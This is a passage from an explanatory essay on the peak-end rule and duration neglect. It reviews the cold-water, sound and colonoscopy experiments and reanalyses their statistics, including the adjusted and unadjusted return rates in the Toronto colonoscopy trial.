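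The same researchers then went beyond correlations by changing the moments themselves. They added colour and cartoon-like characters to the page that marks the end of the learning task, to the final check-in page, to both or to neither, with 14 students in each group. Improving either page raised the overall judgment, but improving both raised it by less than the two separate gains combined. The formula with fixed weights does not require the gains to add up, because $P$ is a maximum. A better final page raises both $P$ and $E$ if it becomes the best moment of the session, but only $E$ if another page already has a higher rating.

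The evidence for the rule is better outside the laboratory than the VR film suggests. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, analyzed 131,575 reports of well-being that 1,889 people in four samples made during daily life. When people later judged the whole period, its peak and its end had a disproportionate influence. The size of this influence depended on whether the later question was global or more specific, and on whether the researchers defined a peak or an end as a single moment, a day or a week. Researchers studying the same people could therefore reach different conclusions about the rule by asking different questions.

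### Trend, endings and fading

Whether an experience gets better or worse over time may also affect how people remember it. In Ariely's vise experiment, people judged rising pressure more painful than steady pressure, and falling pressure the least painful.

| Series | Mean | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

All three series have the same mean. An equal average of peak and end gives 6 for the rising series, making it the worst, and 4 for each of the other two. If the weights can differ, the steady series comes out worse than the falling one by $2(w_E - w_P)$, so the formula gives Ariely's order only if the end counts for more than the peak. In the rough weights for the film clips, the peak counted for more. Either the weights differ from one kind of experience to another, or people respond to the change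 itself and the formula needs a term for change. Rozin and colleagues' results favour adding that term, at least for music, because large increases in intensity from one moment to the next also predicted what listeners remembered.

It is also unclear whether endings count for more simply because they come last. Some researchers have reproduced the usual end effects and found evidence that other processes caused them. One candidate is what the ending means. In a 1991 experiment by Fredrickson, students talked with a new acquaintance for three half-hour sessions. Some believed the conversations would end that day, and others expected them to continue on a later day. Overall impressions of the relationship closely matched feelings during the last conversation among students who thought it was over, but not among those who expected to continue, although the conversation was just as recent for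 both groups. Carmon and Kahneman found something similar in simulated queues. People who joined a short queue felt hopeful for a long time, even when it moved slowly, and then became disappointed. Their overall judgments reflected only the disappointment.

Another possibility is that earlier moments fade. Lim and colleagues tried models of this kind, in which a moment counts for less the further back it lies. In the simplest form,

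$$R = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta^{\,n-i} u_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta^{\,n-i}},$$

where $u_i$ is the rating of the $i$-th of $n$ moments and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the share of its weight that a moment keeps with each step into the past. At $\delta = 1$ this is the mean, and as $\delta$ approaches 0 only the end is left. At $\delta = 0.5$, the series 2-5-8 scores 6.3 and 2-5-8-4 scores 5.1, so fading reproduces Varey and Kahneman's result with no special role for the peak. Lim and colleagues got a better fit by letting the rate of fading also depend on how much the men liked each picture. The men's rates of fading correlated with their working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind for a short time. This fits earlier findings that Lim and colleagues review, in which the peak-end pattern disappeared when people had an easy task and no distractions. People may rely on a few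 moments mainly when they cannot keep track of them all.

### The delay before the question

Fredrickson and Kahneman ran a second experiment to test what happens when people judge the clips later. They showed the same clips to 96 students who gave no momentary ratings. At the end of the session, the students ranked the clips by how much each would add to the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a tape for other viewers. Half of them knew about the ranking in advance. For aversive clips, duration correlated 0.24 with the rankings of students who knew and 0.12 with the rankings of those who did not. The difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant at the conventional level.

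The delay had a clearer effect on which pleasant clips people preferred. Rankings by students who knew about the task correlated 0.81 with the evaluations from the first experiment, while rankings by students who relied on memory correlated only 0.48. In the rankings from memory, the puppy playing with a flower moved up and the waves moved down. Fredrickson and Kahneman suggest that these students were judging the idea of a clip rather than recalling how it had felt, and a puppy is a more appealing idea than a wave. If that is right, part of a remembered evaluation does not come from the experience, and neither does anything that people's expectations add to it.

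The students waited less than an hour. Over longer delays, the peak and the end seem to predict the remembered evaluation less well. The VR film is one piece of evidence for this. Strijbosch and colleagues also cite a study of holidays in which peak and end predicted the overall evaluation three weeks after the trip but not seven weeks after.

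## Cold-water trials: choosing to repeat the longer pain

If people choose by memory, and memory follows the worst and last moments, then adding a milder ending to a painful experience should make people more willing to repeat it. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested this prediction with cold water. Most of the film and music experiments ended with the remembered evaluation, but this one then had people make a choice whose outcome they expected to experience.

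The participants were 32 male students at the University of California. In the short trial, each student held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which is still painful, though most people find it distinctly less so. Half of the students had the short trial first, and the researchers also varied which hand went with which trial.

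The students did not know that the trials would differ. The experimenter told them that the study compared the two hands, and hidden pumps changed the temperature without an audible switch. During each trial, the student rated his pain by adjusting a control that lit up to 14 red lights, from none for no pain to 14 for intolerable pain. After each trial, he worked on a personality questionnaire for seven minutes.

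Before the third trial, the experimenter asked the student which of the first two he would choose if the researchers paid him to come back the next day and repeat one, and which he wanted to repeat now. He compared the two trials only after choosing, using scales from −5 to +5 to say which had caused more discomfort overall, lasted longer, been colder at its worst and been tougher to cope with.

### Who chose the long trial

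Of the 32 students, 22 chose to repeat the long trial, though none would have if they had all been trying to minimise pain. If each had chosen by coin toss, a result at least this favourable to the long trial would have come up about one time in 40. In the replication without momentary ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Across the two experiments, 46 of 69 people (67%) chose the long trial, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 78%.

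The researchers replaced two students whose answers to the two choice questions differed. Including them would put the share of students in the main experiment who chose to repeat the longer trial between 65% and 71%, so replacing them made little difference. Neither the order of the trials nor the hand used affected the choice.

Choices depended on whether the warmer water brought relief. For 21 students, discomfort fell by at least two points in the last 30 seconds, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4, and 17 of them chose the long trial. The other 11 reported a fall of one point or less or, in two cases, a rise. Six of them chose the short trial and five chose the long one. The peak-end rule predicts the difference between the groups, because the long trial had a better ending only for people who felt the change. People who added up their pain should have chosen the short trial in either group.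 The second group is so small that one changed answer would have reversed its majority.

### What the sum, the mean and the peak-end rule predict

Across all 32 students, the average rating at 60 seconds was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, so the trials hurt about equally up to that point. During the last 30 seconds of the long trial, the average rating fell by 2.65, to about 5.7. If it fell steadily, it averaged about 7.0 over those 30 seconds.

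If the pain was worst at 60 seconds, the peak-end average is about 8.4 for the short trial and $(8.3 + 5.7)/2 \approx 7.0$ for the long one, which favours the long trial. The sum favours the short trial, because the extra 30 seconds add about $30 \times 7.0 = 210$ to the long trial's sum, whatever happened earlier.

Extra pain lowers the mean rating only if it is milder than the average so far, so the long trial has the lower mean only if its first 60 seconds averaged more than 7.0. The rating at 60 seconds is not enough to determine that average, because a hand that goes in warm takes time to start hurting. The table shows two invented cases in which the rating rises in a straight line from 0 to 8.4 and stays there until 60 seconds. All its figures are approximate.

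| Score | Climb lasts | Short trial | Long trial | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60 seconds | 252 | 462 | Short |
| Sum | 10 seconds | 462 | 672 | Short |
| Mean | 60 seconds | 4.2 | 5.1 | Short |
| Mean | 10 seconds | 7.7 | 7.5 | Long |
| Peak-end average | Either | 8.4 | 7.0 | Long |

With a climb of this shape, the mean favours the long trial only if the pain reaches its full level within about 20 seconds, or about 29 seconds for the 21 students who felt clear relief. *Preference for Past Pain* (Wheeler, 2016) cites earlier research that found cold-water pain generally grows the longer the hand stays in. If the pain climbed slowly, the experiment is evidence against the mean as well as the sum, but if it climbed fast, the experiment can't distinguish the mean from the peak-end rule. The experiment is therefore a strong test of the sum, which favours the short trial however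 the pain climbs, but a much weaker test of which average people use.

### The same choice with unpleasant sounds

Schreiber and Kahneman (2000) got a similar result with sounds. People heard two unpleasant sounds in immediate succession and said which they would rather hear again later in the session. In one pair, one sound lasted 10 seconds at 78 decibels, and the other was the same sound followed by four more seconds at 66 decibels. *Back to Bentham*, by Kahneman and colleagues, reports that people significantly preferred to repeat the longer sound in such pairs. Since they chose just after the second sound ended, the preference does not seem to require a long delay or much forgetting.

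Sounds are also easy to present many times, so the researchers could test whether duration affected people's ratings. It did, but not in proportion to how unpleasant each second was. In a sum of momentary ratings, ten extra seconds at level 8 add 80 and ten extra seconds at level 2 add only 20. In people's overall ratings, extra time made loud and quiet sounds worse by about the same amount, which Schreiber and Kahneman call an additive duration effect.

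### Does the choice show that people ignore duration?

Ariely and Loewenstein (2000) show in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?* that choosing the longer pain does not prove duration neglect, though it is often taken as proof. A person could add up the pain ratings for every moment and then add the last change in the ratings, so that an improvement at the end lowers the total. The series 2-5-8 would then score 15 + 3 = 18, and the longer series 2-5-8-4 would score 19 − 4 = 15. This person would prefer the longer series despite counting all of its duration. The cold-water choice therefore rules out the plain sum, but it is compatible with a sum that gives extra weight to the ending.

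Kahneman accepted this point. He, Ariely and Loewenstein had written separate replies to each other, but they replaced them with one article that set out where they agreed. In that article, *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein, 2000), they state that violations of this kind do not by themselves demonstrate duration neglect. To test for neglect, researchers have to vary duration separately from the peak, the end and the trend.

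Ariely and Loewenstein did this with 27 annoying sounds, made from nine loudness patterns, each played for 10, 15 and 22.5 seconds. They ran four experiments with the same sounds and changed only how people evaluated them. In two, people compared each sound with a 15-second standard sound of medium loudness. The table gives the average standardised weight of each feature.

| How people evaluated each sound | Peak | End | Duration |
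|---|---|---|---|
| Rated it on its own | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Named a price for hearing it again | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Rated it against the standard sound | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Chose between it and the standard sound | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Duration had little weight when people rated a sound on its own, but about as much weight as the ending when they chose. People believed that their prices and choices would determine what they heard next, although the researchers did not make them hear the sounds again. The weights partly reflect the range of lengths and loudness in the experiment, so they do not show that duration and endings matter equally in general. The difference between rows is more informative. A remembered evaluation collected as a single rating can leave out something that similar people consider when choosing.

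One reason may be that people understand the rating question differently from how researchers intend it. If a colleague asks how a trip to the Grand Canyon was, a good answer describes what the place is like. An answer made more enthusiastic just because the visit lasted two weeks would mislead a colleague planning to spend a day there.

Kahneman objects that the experiments almost guaranteed an effect of duration, because anyone who hears the same patterns at three lengths will notice length. In ordinary life, he argues, people evaluate events one at a time and then choose from memory. According to Ariely and colleagues, Ariely and Loewenstein replied that earlier experiments with similar designs had found much weaker effects. Repetition also cannot explain the differences between the four experiments, since all of them used the same 27 sounds. Repetition probably raised the weight of duration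 in all four, and asking for a decision or a comparison raised it further.

Ariely and Loewenstein also disagree with Kahneman about how often a memory without duration leads to a bad choice. They argue that such a memory is usually more useful, because a person who remembers how bad a typical minute was can combine this with the known length of the next experience. If the memory included the old length, the person would have to remove it first. On their account, leaving duration out causes trouble only when people don't know how long the next experience will last, cannot control its length, and can expect it to be about as long as the last one. The cold-water experiment meets these conditions, since the third trial was to be an exact repeat of one of the first two, and nobody told the students how long either had lasted. Ariely and Loewenstein think this combination is rare outside the laboratory,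 while Kahneman thinks people often choose without considering duration.

### Decisions about a stated length of pain

People do respond to duration when they know it in advance. In Read and Loewenstein's *Enduring Pain for Money* (1999), 82 students and staff at the University of Illinois considered 15 offers, each paying $1, $3 or $5 to keep a hand in ice water for 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 minutes. A random draw at a later session would pick one offer, and anyone who had accepted it would have to go through with it. The measure of willingness was the number of offers a person accepted.

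People accepted fewer offers as the immersion got longer, so Read and Loewenstein concluded that duration neglect arises when people look back on an experience. Their conclusion fits the cold-water experiment, where the students had to remember how long each of the two trials had lasted.

Read and Loewenstein mainly wanted to know how the memory of pain changes over time. Everyone except a control group first kept a hand in water at about 2 °C for 30 seconds. Some focused on the cold, while others, who thought the study was about manual dexterity, concentrated on turning a nut on a bolt. Within each group, some people responded to the offers immediately and others a week later.

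People given the distracting task accepted 2.6 offers on average if they answered immediately and 5.6 if they answered a week later. For people who had attended to the cold, the averages were 4.7 and 3.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Read and Loewenstein suggest that distraction leaves mainly an emotional memory of pain, which fades quickly. The same 30 seconds of pain, with the same summed total, can therefore lead to different choices depending on when someone has to choose.

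Earlier decisions also seemed to influence later ones. When everyone considered the offers again a week after first answering, 51% accepted the same number and another 26% changed by only one. The distracted people who had first answered immediately now accepted 3.1 offers, still far below the 5.6 of those who first answered after a week. Part of that gap may exist because the first group was now deciding about pain that day and the second about pain a week away. But if a first decision does influence the next one, repeated choices partly reflect the first choice.

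The control group, who had seen the ice water but not felt it, accepted 9.9 offers on average, against 4.2 for everyone who had felt it. Yet the two groups gave almost identical ratings of how intense and distressing the pain was or would be. The control group was predicting rather than remembering, and the two groups may have meant different things by the same number, so the result is weak evidence about how well one person's memory predicts that person's choice. It is a reason for caution when comparing ratings between people.

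Wheeler later found that trying the water first had a similar effect. She offered 173 people in Chicago between $1 and $6 to keep a hand in ice water for 90 seconds. People who had first tried it for 15 seconds required $2.67 on average, compared with $1.66 for people who had not. Almost all of the difference came from the campus laboratory, where the averages were $3.18 and $1.57. At a second laboratory downtown, they were $1.94 and $1.74, and Wheeler had no clear explanation for why the laboratories differed. Neither her study nor Read and Loewenstein's offered a choice between two immersions that people had already experienced, so neither tests whether the 1993 result replicates.

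### Was the choice a mistake?

Kahneman and colleagues call the preference for the long trial a mistake. No student mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and the researchers doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the warming water. Interviews afterwards ruled out some other explanations. The students had not wanted to endure more pain, they did not describe the last 30 seconds as pleasant, and they felt more relief on taking the hand out after the short trial.

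Ariely and Loewenstein point out that preferring a longer pain with a better ending can make sense if the memory is easier to live with or the next occasion causes less dread. This is a reasonable defence for a medical examination that someone will need again in a few years. It fits the cold-water trials poorly, since the third trial was about to begin and the students expected no fourth. Kahneman and colleagues also conclude that the students chose the longer trial because they disliked the memory of it less, not because they were accepting extra pain to gain a better memory.

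The claim that students knew which trial was longer but did not use this knowledge needs qualifying. On average, they rated the long trial as longer by 1.09 points on a scale from −5 to +5, but only 17 of the 32 students judged it to be longer. Six said it was shorter, and nine reported no difference. Since 22 students chose to repeat the long trial, at least seven of them must have known it was longer. If knowledge and choice were unrelated, the expected number would be about 12. The others who chose it may have overlooked the difference rather than disregarded it.

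The strongest correlation in the paper has a similar weakness. Students' choices correlated 0.80 with their comparison of the trials' overall discomfort and only 0.16 with their comparison of durations. These are biserial correlations, which assume that a continuous preference underlies each two-way choice. They run higher than ordinary correlations, and 0.80 here corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.61. More importantly, the students made these comparisons after choosing. Someone who has just picked the long trial has a reason to say that the short one was worse, which could raise the correlation even if memory played little part in the choice.

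Some of the students' comparisons of the trials were false in a way that would have helped justify repeating the longer one. Students tended to say that the short trial had been colder at its worst, although the coldest water was the same temperature in both trials. This tendency fell just short of statistical significance. Their answers about coldness correlated 0.69 with their answers about overall discomfort, whereas their judgments of duration correlated only 0.08 with discomfort. Kahneman and colleagues interpret the low correlation for duration to mean that students felt little pressure to distort the facts about duration to fit their impression of the trials. That is some evidence that students weren't adjusting their answers to justify their choice, though people may find it easier to adjust a vague impression of coldness than a fact about which trial was longer. Choosing the longer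 trial was also sensible for a student who sincerely, but falsely, believed that the short trial was colder.

The students' discomfort ratings during the trials avoid this problem because they came before the choice. Students whose discomfort fell more at the end of the long trial were more likely to choose to repeat it, with a biserial correlation of 0.38. This correlation is about half as strong as the one between choice and remembered discomfort. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the ending affects choice than that remembered discomfort explains nearly all of that effect.

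The unpublished experiments with side-by-side descriptions are the best evidence that the choice was a mistake by the students' own standards, because almost nobody in them wanted the longer trial. After comparing the durations, one student muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Practice alone may not correct the error. In the sound experiment, people made ten decisions, five of them between a longer and a shorter sound, and their preferences did not change as they went along.

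## Colonoscopy: remembered pain and returning for another examination

Colonoscopy patients may decide years later whether to have another examination, and the decision can affect their health. In the cold-water and sound experiments, people chose minutes after the experience, and the choice mattered little. Health systems also keep records of which patients return. Kahneman and Redelmeier ran two studies of colonoscopy patients. The first compared momentary ratings with memory, and the second also counted how many patients returned.

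### Pain during the procedure and pain in memory

In *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments* (1996), Redelmeier and Kahneman recorded the pain of 154 people having a colonoscopy and 133 having lithotripsy, a treatment that breaks up stones in the body. Patients moved a marker on a computer screen every 60 seconds to show how much pain they were in. Within an hour of the procedure, they judged the total pain they had experienced.

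Patients' remembered pain correlated 0.64 with peak pain and 0.44 with pain in the last three minutes, according to *The problem with retrospective reports* (2011), a blog post that summarises the study. The longest colonoscopy took more than ten times as long as the shortest, yet Redelmeier and Kahneman found that patients did not remember lengthy procedures as particularly aversive. The pattern held for both colonoscopy and lithotripsy, although colonoscopy tended to hurt more at the start and lithotripsy more towards the end.

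This result is more striking because the researchers asked patients for a total, which should grow with every painful minute. Ariely and Loewenstein's defence of answers that ignore length therefore does not easily apply. Some patients may have taken "total" to mean "overall", but it would have been hard to ask for a sum more directly without explaining the arithmetic.

### The randomised trial

The first study could not show that a gentler ending causes a better memory, because patients whose procedures ended gently may have differed in other ways. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, therefore assigned the ending at random. Between November 1994 and December 1995, they approached 733 outpatients who needed a colonoscopy at a Toronto hospital, and 682 agreed to take part. About half had the standard procedure. For the others, the doctor left the tip of the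 instrument in the rectum, without moving it, for up to three minutes before taking it out.

Doctors opened a sealed envelope to learn a patient's group only after the instrument had gone as far into the bowel as it would go, so they could not treat the groups differently before then. The staff stayed in their places during the extra minutes, and nobody told patients their group.

Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute. After the sedation wore off, they marked their total discomfort on a 10-centimetre line and ranked the colonoscopy among eight unpleasant experiences, including an average visit to the dentist and two days in bed with the flu. The table gives the group averages. Its figures for summed pain are approximate and were calculated by multiplying mean pain by duration.

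| Measure | Standard procedure | Longer procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Peak pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last 3 minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Mean pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Summed pain (rating × minutes) | 99 | 97 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Rank among eight experiences (8 = worst) | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

Patients remembered the colonoscopy more favorably on both measures after the gentler ending, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance (P = 0.006 for the rating and 0.002 for the ranking). The share of patients who ranked colonoscopy as the worst of the eight experiences fell from 14.0% to 8.3%. The average effect was small, however. Half a point is about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the remembered evaluations of the two groups overlapped almost completely.

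### Did the longer procedure contain more pain?

People often describe the trial as a clinical version of the cold-water experiment, with patients feeling more pain but remembering it as less unpleasant. By design, the extra minutes could only add pain. If they hurt about as much as the last three minutes did on average, three of them would add roughly $3 \times 1.7 \approx 5$ points to a summed rating of about 99.

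The recorded ratings do not show this increase. The estimated sum was slightly lower in the longer-procedure group, at 97 against 99. Each sum is the group's mean pain multiplied by its mean duration, which is a reasonable estimate because the two were almost uncorrelated across patients (0.01). Procedure length varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 15 minutes, so the difference between the sums has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, and an increase of 5 points could easily go undetected. The same variation explains how a pause of up to three minutes left the average procedure less than a minute longer.

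The summed ratings therefore give no clear reason to expect the longer-procedure group to return less often. In the cold-water experiment, summed discomfort was lower in the short trial for every student, so choosing the long trial went against the summed ratings. Patients in the colonoscopy trial did not choose between a short and a long procedure. Each had only one, and later either had another colonoscopy or did not.

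### The mean predicted memory best

Remembered discomfort in the trial correlated more strongly with mean pain (0.56) than with peak pain (0.44) or pain in the last three minutes (0.33), although the trial is well known as evidence for the peak-end rule. Correlations with the rankings followed the same order, at 0.33, 0.26 and 0.22. Duration correlated only 0.10 with remembered discomfort.

Redelmeier and colleagues do not report a correlation for peak and final pain combined, but the two separate figures limit how high it could be. If peak and final pain were unrelated to each other, the best weighted combination of them would correlate

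$$\sqrt{0.44^2 + 0.33^2} = 0.55$$

with remembered discomfort, which is about the same as the mean. If they were positively related, as they probably were, the combination would do worse. At a correlation of 0.3 between them, for example, the figure falls to 0.49. This agrees with the near-tie in the meta-analysis by Alaybek and colleagues.

The experimental change is stronger evidence for the influence of the ending than these correlations are. Across patients, a one-point difference in mean pain was associated with a difference of about $0.56 \times 2.55/1.9 \approx 0.75$ points in remembered discomfort, where 2.55 and 1.9 are the standard deviations of remembered discomfort and mean pain. The gentler ending lowered mean pain by 0.2, so if remembered discomfort depended only on mean pain, it should have fallen by about 0.15. It fell by 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1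 to 0.9. An equal average of peak and end pain would have fallen by 0.45. The last minutes therefore probably affected memory more than their share of the time would suggest, although the lower limit of the interval is close to the 0.15 predicted from mean pain.

No correlation between summed pain and memory appears in the paper, because Redelmeier and colleagues never computed a sum. It can be estimated. Write $M$ for a patient's mean pain, $T$ for the duration and $U = MT$ for the sum, with bars for averages across patients. Then

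$$U - \bar M\bar T = \bar T\,(M-\bar M) + \bar M\,(T-\bar T) + (M-\bar M)(T-\bar T).$$

The first two terms each have a standard deviation of about 52, so differences in mean pain and differences in duration contribute about equally to the variation in the sum. With the third term included, the standard deviation of the sum is about 78. If the third term is unrelated to memory, the correlation between the sum and remembered discomfort is approximately

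$$\frac{0.56 \times 52 + 0.10 \times 52}{78} \approx 0.44.$$

The sum would therefore predict remembered discomfort about as well as peak pain alone and worse than the mean. Half of its variation comes from duration, which patients' memories barely reflected. But patients with a higher sum tended to remember more discomfort, since the sum also depends on how much each minute hurt.

### Who came back

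In Ontario, only physicians perform colonoscopies, and the province pays them through a billing system. Redelmeier and colleagues searched its records up to August 2000 for each patient's next colonoscopy, wherever it took place. The median follow-up was 5.3 years. The researchers had planned the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 10 percentage points.

The researchers found a smaller difference. Of the patients who had the longer procedure, 53% returned, compared with 48% of the others. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of returning in the two groups, was 1.18, where 1 means no difference. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 1.59, which includes a modest reduction in return as well as a substantial increase. This comparison of rates was the main analysis the researchers had planned, and the difference was not statistically significant.

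The better-known figure, an odds ratio of 1.41 (1.02 to 1.96, P = 0.038), comes from a second analysis, a regression that adjusted for three chance differences between the groups. Patients who had the standard procedure were more likely to have had a colonoscopy before (47%, compared with 41% in the longer-procedure group), to have come for a follow-up examination, and to have abnormal findings. All three strongly predicted return, so the standard group was more likely to return regardless of how the procedure ended.

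Among patients with a previous colonoscopy, 67% of each group returned for another. Among the others, 42% returned after the longer procedure and 32% after the standard one. If both groups had included the same share of patients with a previous colonoscopy, 44%, the overall return rates would have been about 53% and 47%, a gap of nearly 6 points. Without this adjustment, the rounded figures give a gap of 4 points.

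Adjusting for such differences is a legitimate way to analyse a randomised trial and often gives a more precise estimate. But the researchers chose the three predictors by a stepwise procedure, which keeps those that turn out to matter in the data. Readers cannot tell how many other reasonable sets of predictors would also have made the result statistically significant. Adding strong predictors to this kind of regression also tends to move the odds ratio further from 1, even when the groups are perfectly balanced, so 1.18 and 1.41 do not estimate exactly the same quantity. The trial gives weak evidence that a gentler ending makes patients more likely to return, and the size of the effect is very uncertain.

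Later accounts often leave out the adjustment. In *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, a paper on whether doctors may lengthen a painful procedure without telling the patient why, Armitage (2025) writes that return rates were "significantly higher" after the longer procedure and does not mention the adjustment.

### Patients with less medical reason to return

Redelmeier and colleagues also divided patients by how many of the three predictors they had. Among the 426 with none or one, 43% returned after the longer procedure and 32% after the standard one (P = 0.023). Among the 256 with two or three, the rates were 72% and 71%. The researchers estimate that, among patients with none or one, one more would return for every nine given the longer procedure.

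Patients with an obvious medical reason to return may do so whatever they remember, while memory influences the others. The ending reduced remembered discomfort in both groups, from 4.7 to 3.9 among patients with more predictors and from 5.1 to 4.6 among patients with fewer, so the better memory seems not to have changed the first group's behaviour. But the difference between the two effects on return rates, 10 percentage points, has a margin of error of about 14, so the effect may have been the same size in both groups. Patients who had come for routine screening, who might be expected to have the most freedom to decide, returned at the same rate after either procedure (49%). Only about 60 of them had each procedure, which is too few to show whether the procedure affected their return.

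### Did memory predict return better than momentary pain?

Patients who remembered the colonoscopy as worse, by either rating or ranking, were less likely to return (P below 0.020 for both). Of those who ranked it the worst of the eight experiences, 45% returned, compared with 64% of those who ranked it the best. None of the measures of pain intensity during the procedure significantly predicted return. Redelmeier and colleagues did not test whether summed pain predicted return.

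Remembered evaluations were only weakly linked to return, so the result favors them less clearly than it seems to. If the chance of returning changes steadily from one rank to the next, the 19-point difference between the best and worst ranks amounts to 2.7 points per rank and a correlation of only about 0.11. In a sample of 682, a correlation must reach about 0.075 to be statistically significant. If pain affected return only through memory, mean pain would correlate with return at about $0.56 \times 0.11 \approx 0.06$, and summed pain at about 0.05. Neither correlation would be likely to reach significance, even though pain would have a real indirect effect. The lack of a significant link between momentary pain and return is therefore as consistent with a small effect as with none. Comparing the two correlations directly would be more informative than noting that only one was significant.

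The gentler ending improved the average ranking by half a place. At 2.7 percentage points per place, its effect on memory would be expected to raise the return rate by only about 1.4 points. A trial designed to detect a 10-point increase had little chance of detecting one that small. The observed increase was 5 points, which is more than memory seems able to explain, so either part of it was due to chance or a brief questionnaire measures only part of what patients remember when they decide whether to return.

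Something other than memory may explain part of the link between remembered discomfort and return. Patients with more predictors of return remembered less discomfort, whichever procedure they had. For example, someone who has already had a colonoscopy may find the next one easier to bear and also have a condition that requires regular examinations. Patients with milder memories would then return more often even if nobody considered their memory when deciding. Redelmeier and colleagues report the link for all patients together and don't show whether it remains among patients with similar medical needs.

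### Other reasons to return or stay away

Returning for another colonoscopy also depends much less on personal preference than choosing which cold-water trial to repeat. Redelmeier and colleagues did not know what doctors had told each patient after the examination, and they acknowledge that a repeat colonoscopy is not always needed. A patient who had normal findings and followed medical advice could still be counted as not returning.

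Doctors can play a large part in whether a patient has another colonoscopy. In *Written Recommendation to Repeat Colonoscopy within 1 Year after Inadequate Bowel Preparation*, only the referring physician could request a repeat examination. Physicians requested one for 61.4% of patients when the colonoscopy report included a written recommendation, compared with 35.5% otherwise. This 26-point difference is about five times the raw difference in the Toronto trial, and it measures physicians' requests rather than patients' memories. In *Predictors of colonoscopy use one year after colonoscopy*, only education and the result of the first examination predicted a repeat within a year. Worry about cancer and perceived risk did not, although the estimates were very imprecise.

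Most of the Toronto patients received midazolam, a sedative that can impair memory, so some may have remembered little of either the peak or the end. Only 10% to 12% had no anaesthetic medication. Redelmeier and colleagues found that allowing for medication did not change the effect of the ending on remembered discomfort. Duration did not predict remembered discomfort even among the unmedicated patients (a correlation of 0.01), so sedation cannot be the only reason why patients neglected duration.

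Power, Wooldrage and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of patient-reported factors of endoscopic screening experience*, studied people from a British screening trial who had all been asked to come back, which makes it easier to see whether memory affects attendance. All had undergone flexible sigmoidoscopy, an examination of only the lower part of the bowel, and the next morning they reported how painful it had been. This is a remembered evaluation, though of pain alone.

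| Remembered pain | Missed repeat sigmoidoscopy | Missed referred colonoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| Mild | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Quite a lot or severe | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Remembered pain did not significantly predict attendance at either examination. Only 60 of 850 people missed the repeat sigmoidoscopy and 60 of 1,788 missed the colonoscopy, so the estimates are imprecise. For the colonoscopy, the odds of staying away after severe pain could have been anywhere from 0.6 to 2.8 times the odds after no pain. But with attendance above 90%, remembered pain could have had little effect on it. People who reported faintness or dizziness after the sigmoidoscopy were more likely to miss the repeat, though only 7 of those 56 people stayed away.

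More people, 18.3%, missed the later surveillance examinations, which doctors usually scheduled after one or three years. Here, attendance varied with beliefs about the tests. Among people who strongly disagreed that they did not need the tests, 14% missed them, compared with 28% of those who agreed. Power and colleagues' questionnaire on the colonoscopy covered satisfaction, worry and reassurance but not how much it had hurt, so this part of the study does not test the effect of remembered pain.

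People who don't return often give pain as the reason. Power and colleagues cite a study in which 65% of those who declined a second sigmoidoscopy after five years mentioned pain and unpleasantness. A review, *Causes of intraprocedural discomfort in colonoscopy*, also links pain to missed appointments. Reasons collected only from people who declined cannot show whether those who attended remembered less pain.

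Stated willingness can be just as misleading in the other direction. In *Outcome and Complications of Colonoscopy*, a study in northern Israel, 95.9% of the screening patients who filled in a questionnaire said they would have another colonoscopy if clinically indicated. About half of the Toronto patients had another within the follow-up period. The figures are compatible because the condition "if clinically indicated" removes the main reason for not returning. But a researcher who used the Israeli answers to measure choice would find almost no variation for any rating to predict.

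### Later trials of gentler endings

*A Randomized Controlled Trial of a Modified Cystoscopy Technique using the Peak-End Rule* (Hetou, Halstuch and colleagues, 2021) tested the same idea in patients having their first cystoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the bladder. For some patients, the doctor left the camera still for two minutes at the end. These patients reported average pain of 12.0 afterwards, compared with 23.2 after the standard procedure (P = 0.039), and less anxiety. Hetou's thesis, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of a Modified Cystoscopy Technique*, had earlier reported results for the first 54 patients, when the averages were 12.0 and 17.2 and the difference could easily have been due to chance. With 82 patients in the final analysis, the size of the benefit remains uncertain. The trial's outcomes were pain and anxiety, not whether patients returned for another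 examination.

Yen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Adding a nonpainful end to reduce pain recollection of Pap smear screening*, tested a gentler ending with 266 women having a Pap test, which screens for cervical cancer. According to *How to reduce pain recollection* (2023), a headache clinic's summary, the operator held the speculum still for 15 more seconds before removing it, and a curtain kept the women from noticing the change. Five minutes later, women who had the gentler ending remembered pain of 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 3.1 in the standard group. The difference is about half a standard deviation, more than twice the effect in the colonoscopy trial. A year later, they still remembered less pain and said they were more willing to have further tests. Stated willingness is closer to a later choice than remembered pain is, but it doesn't show whether the women had those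 tests.

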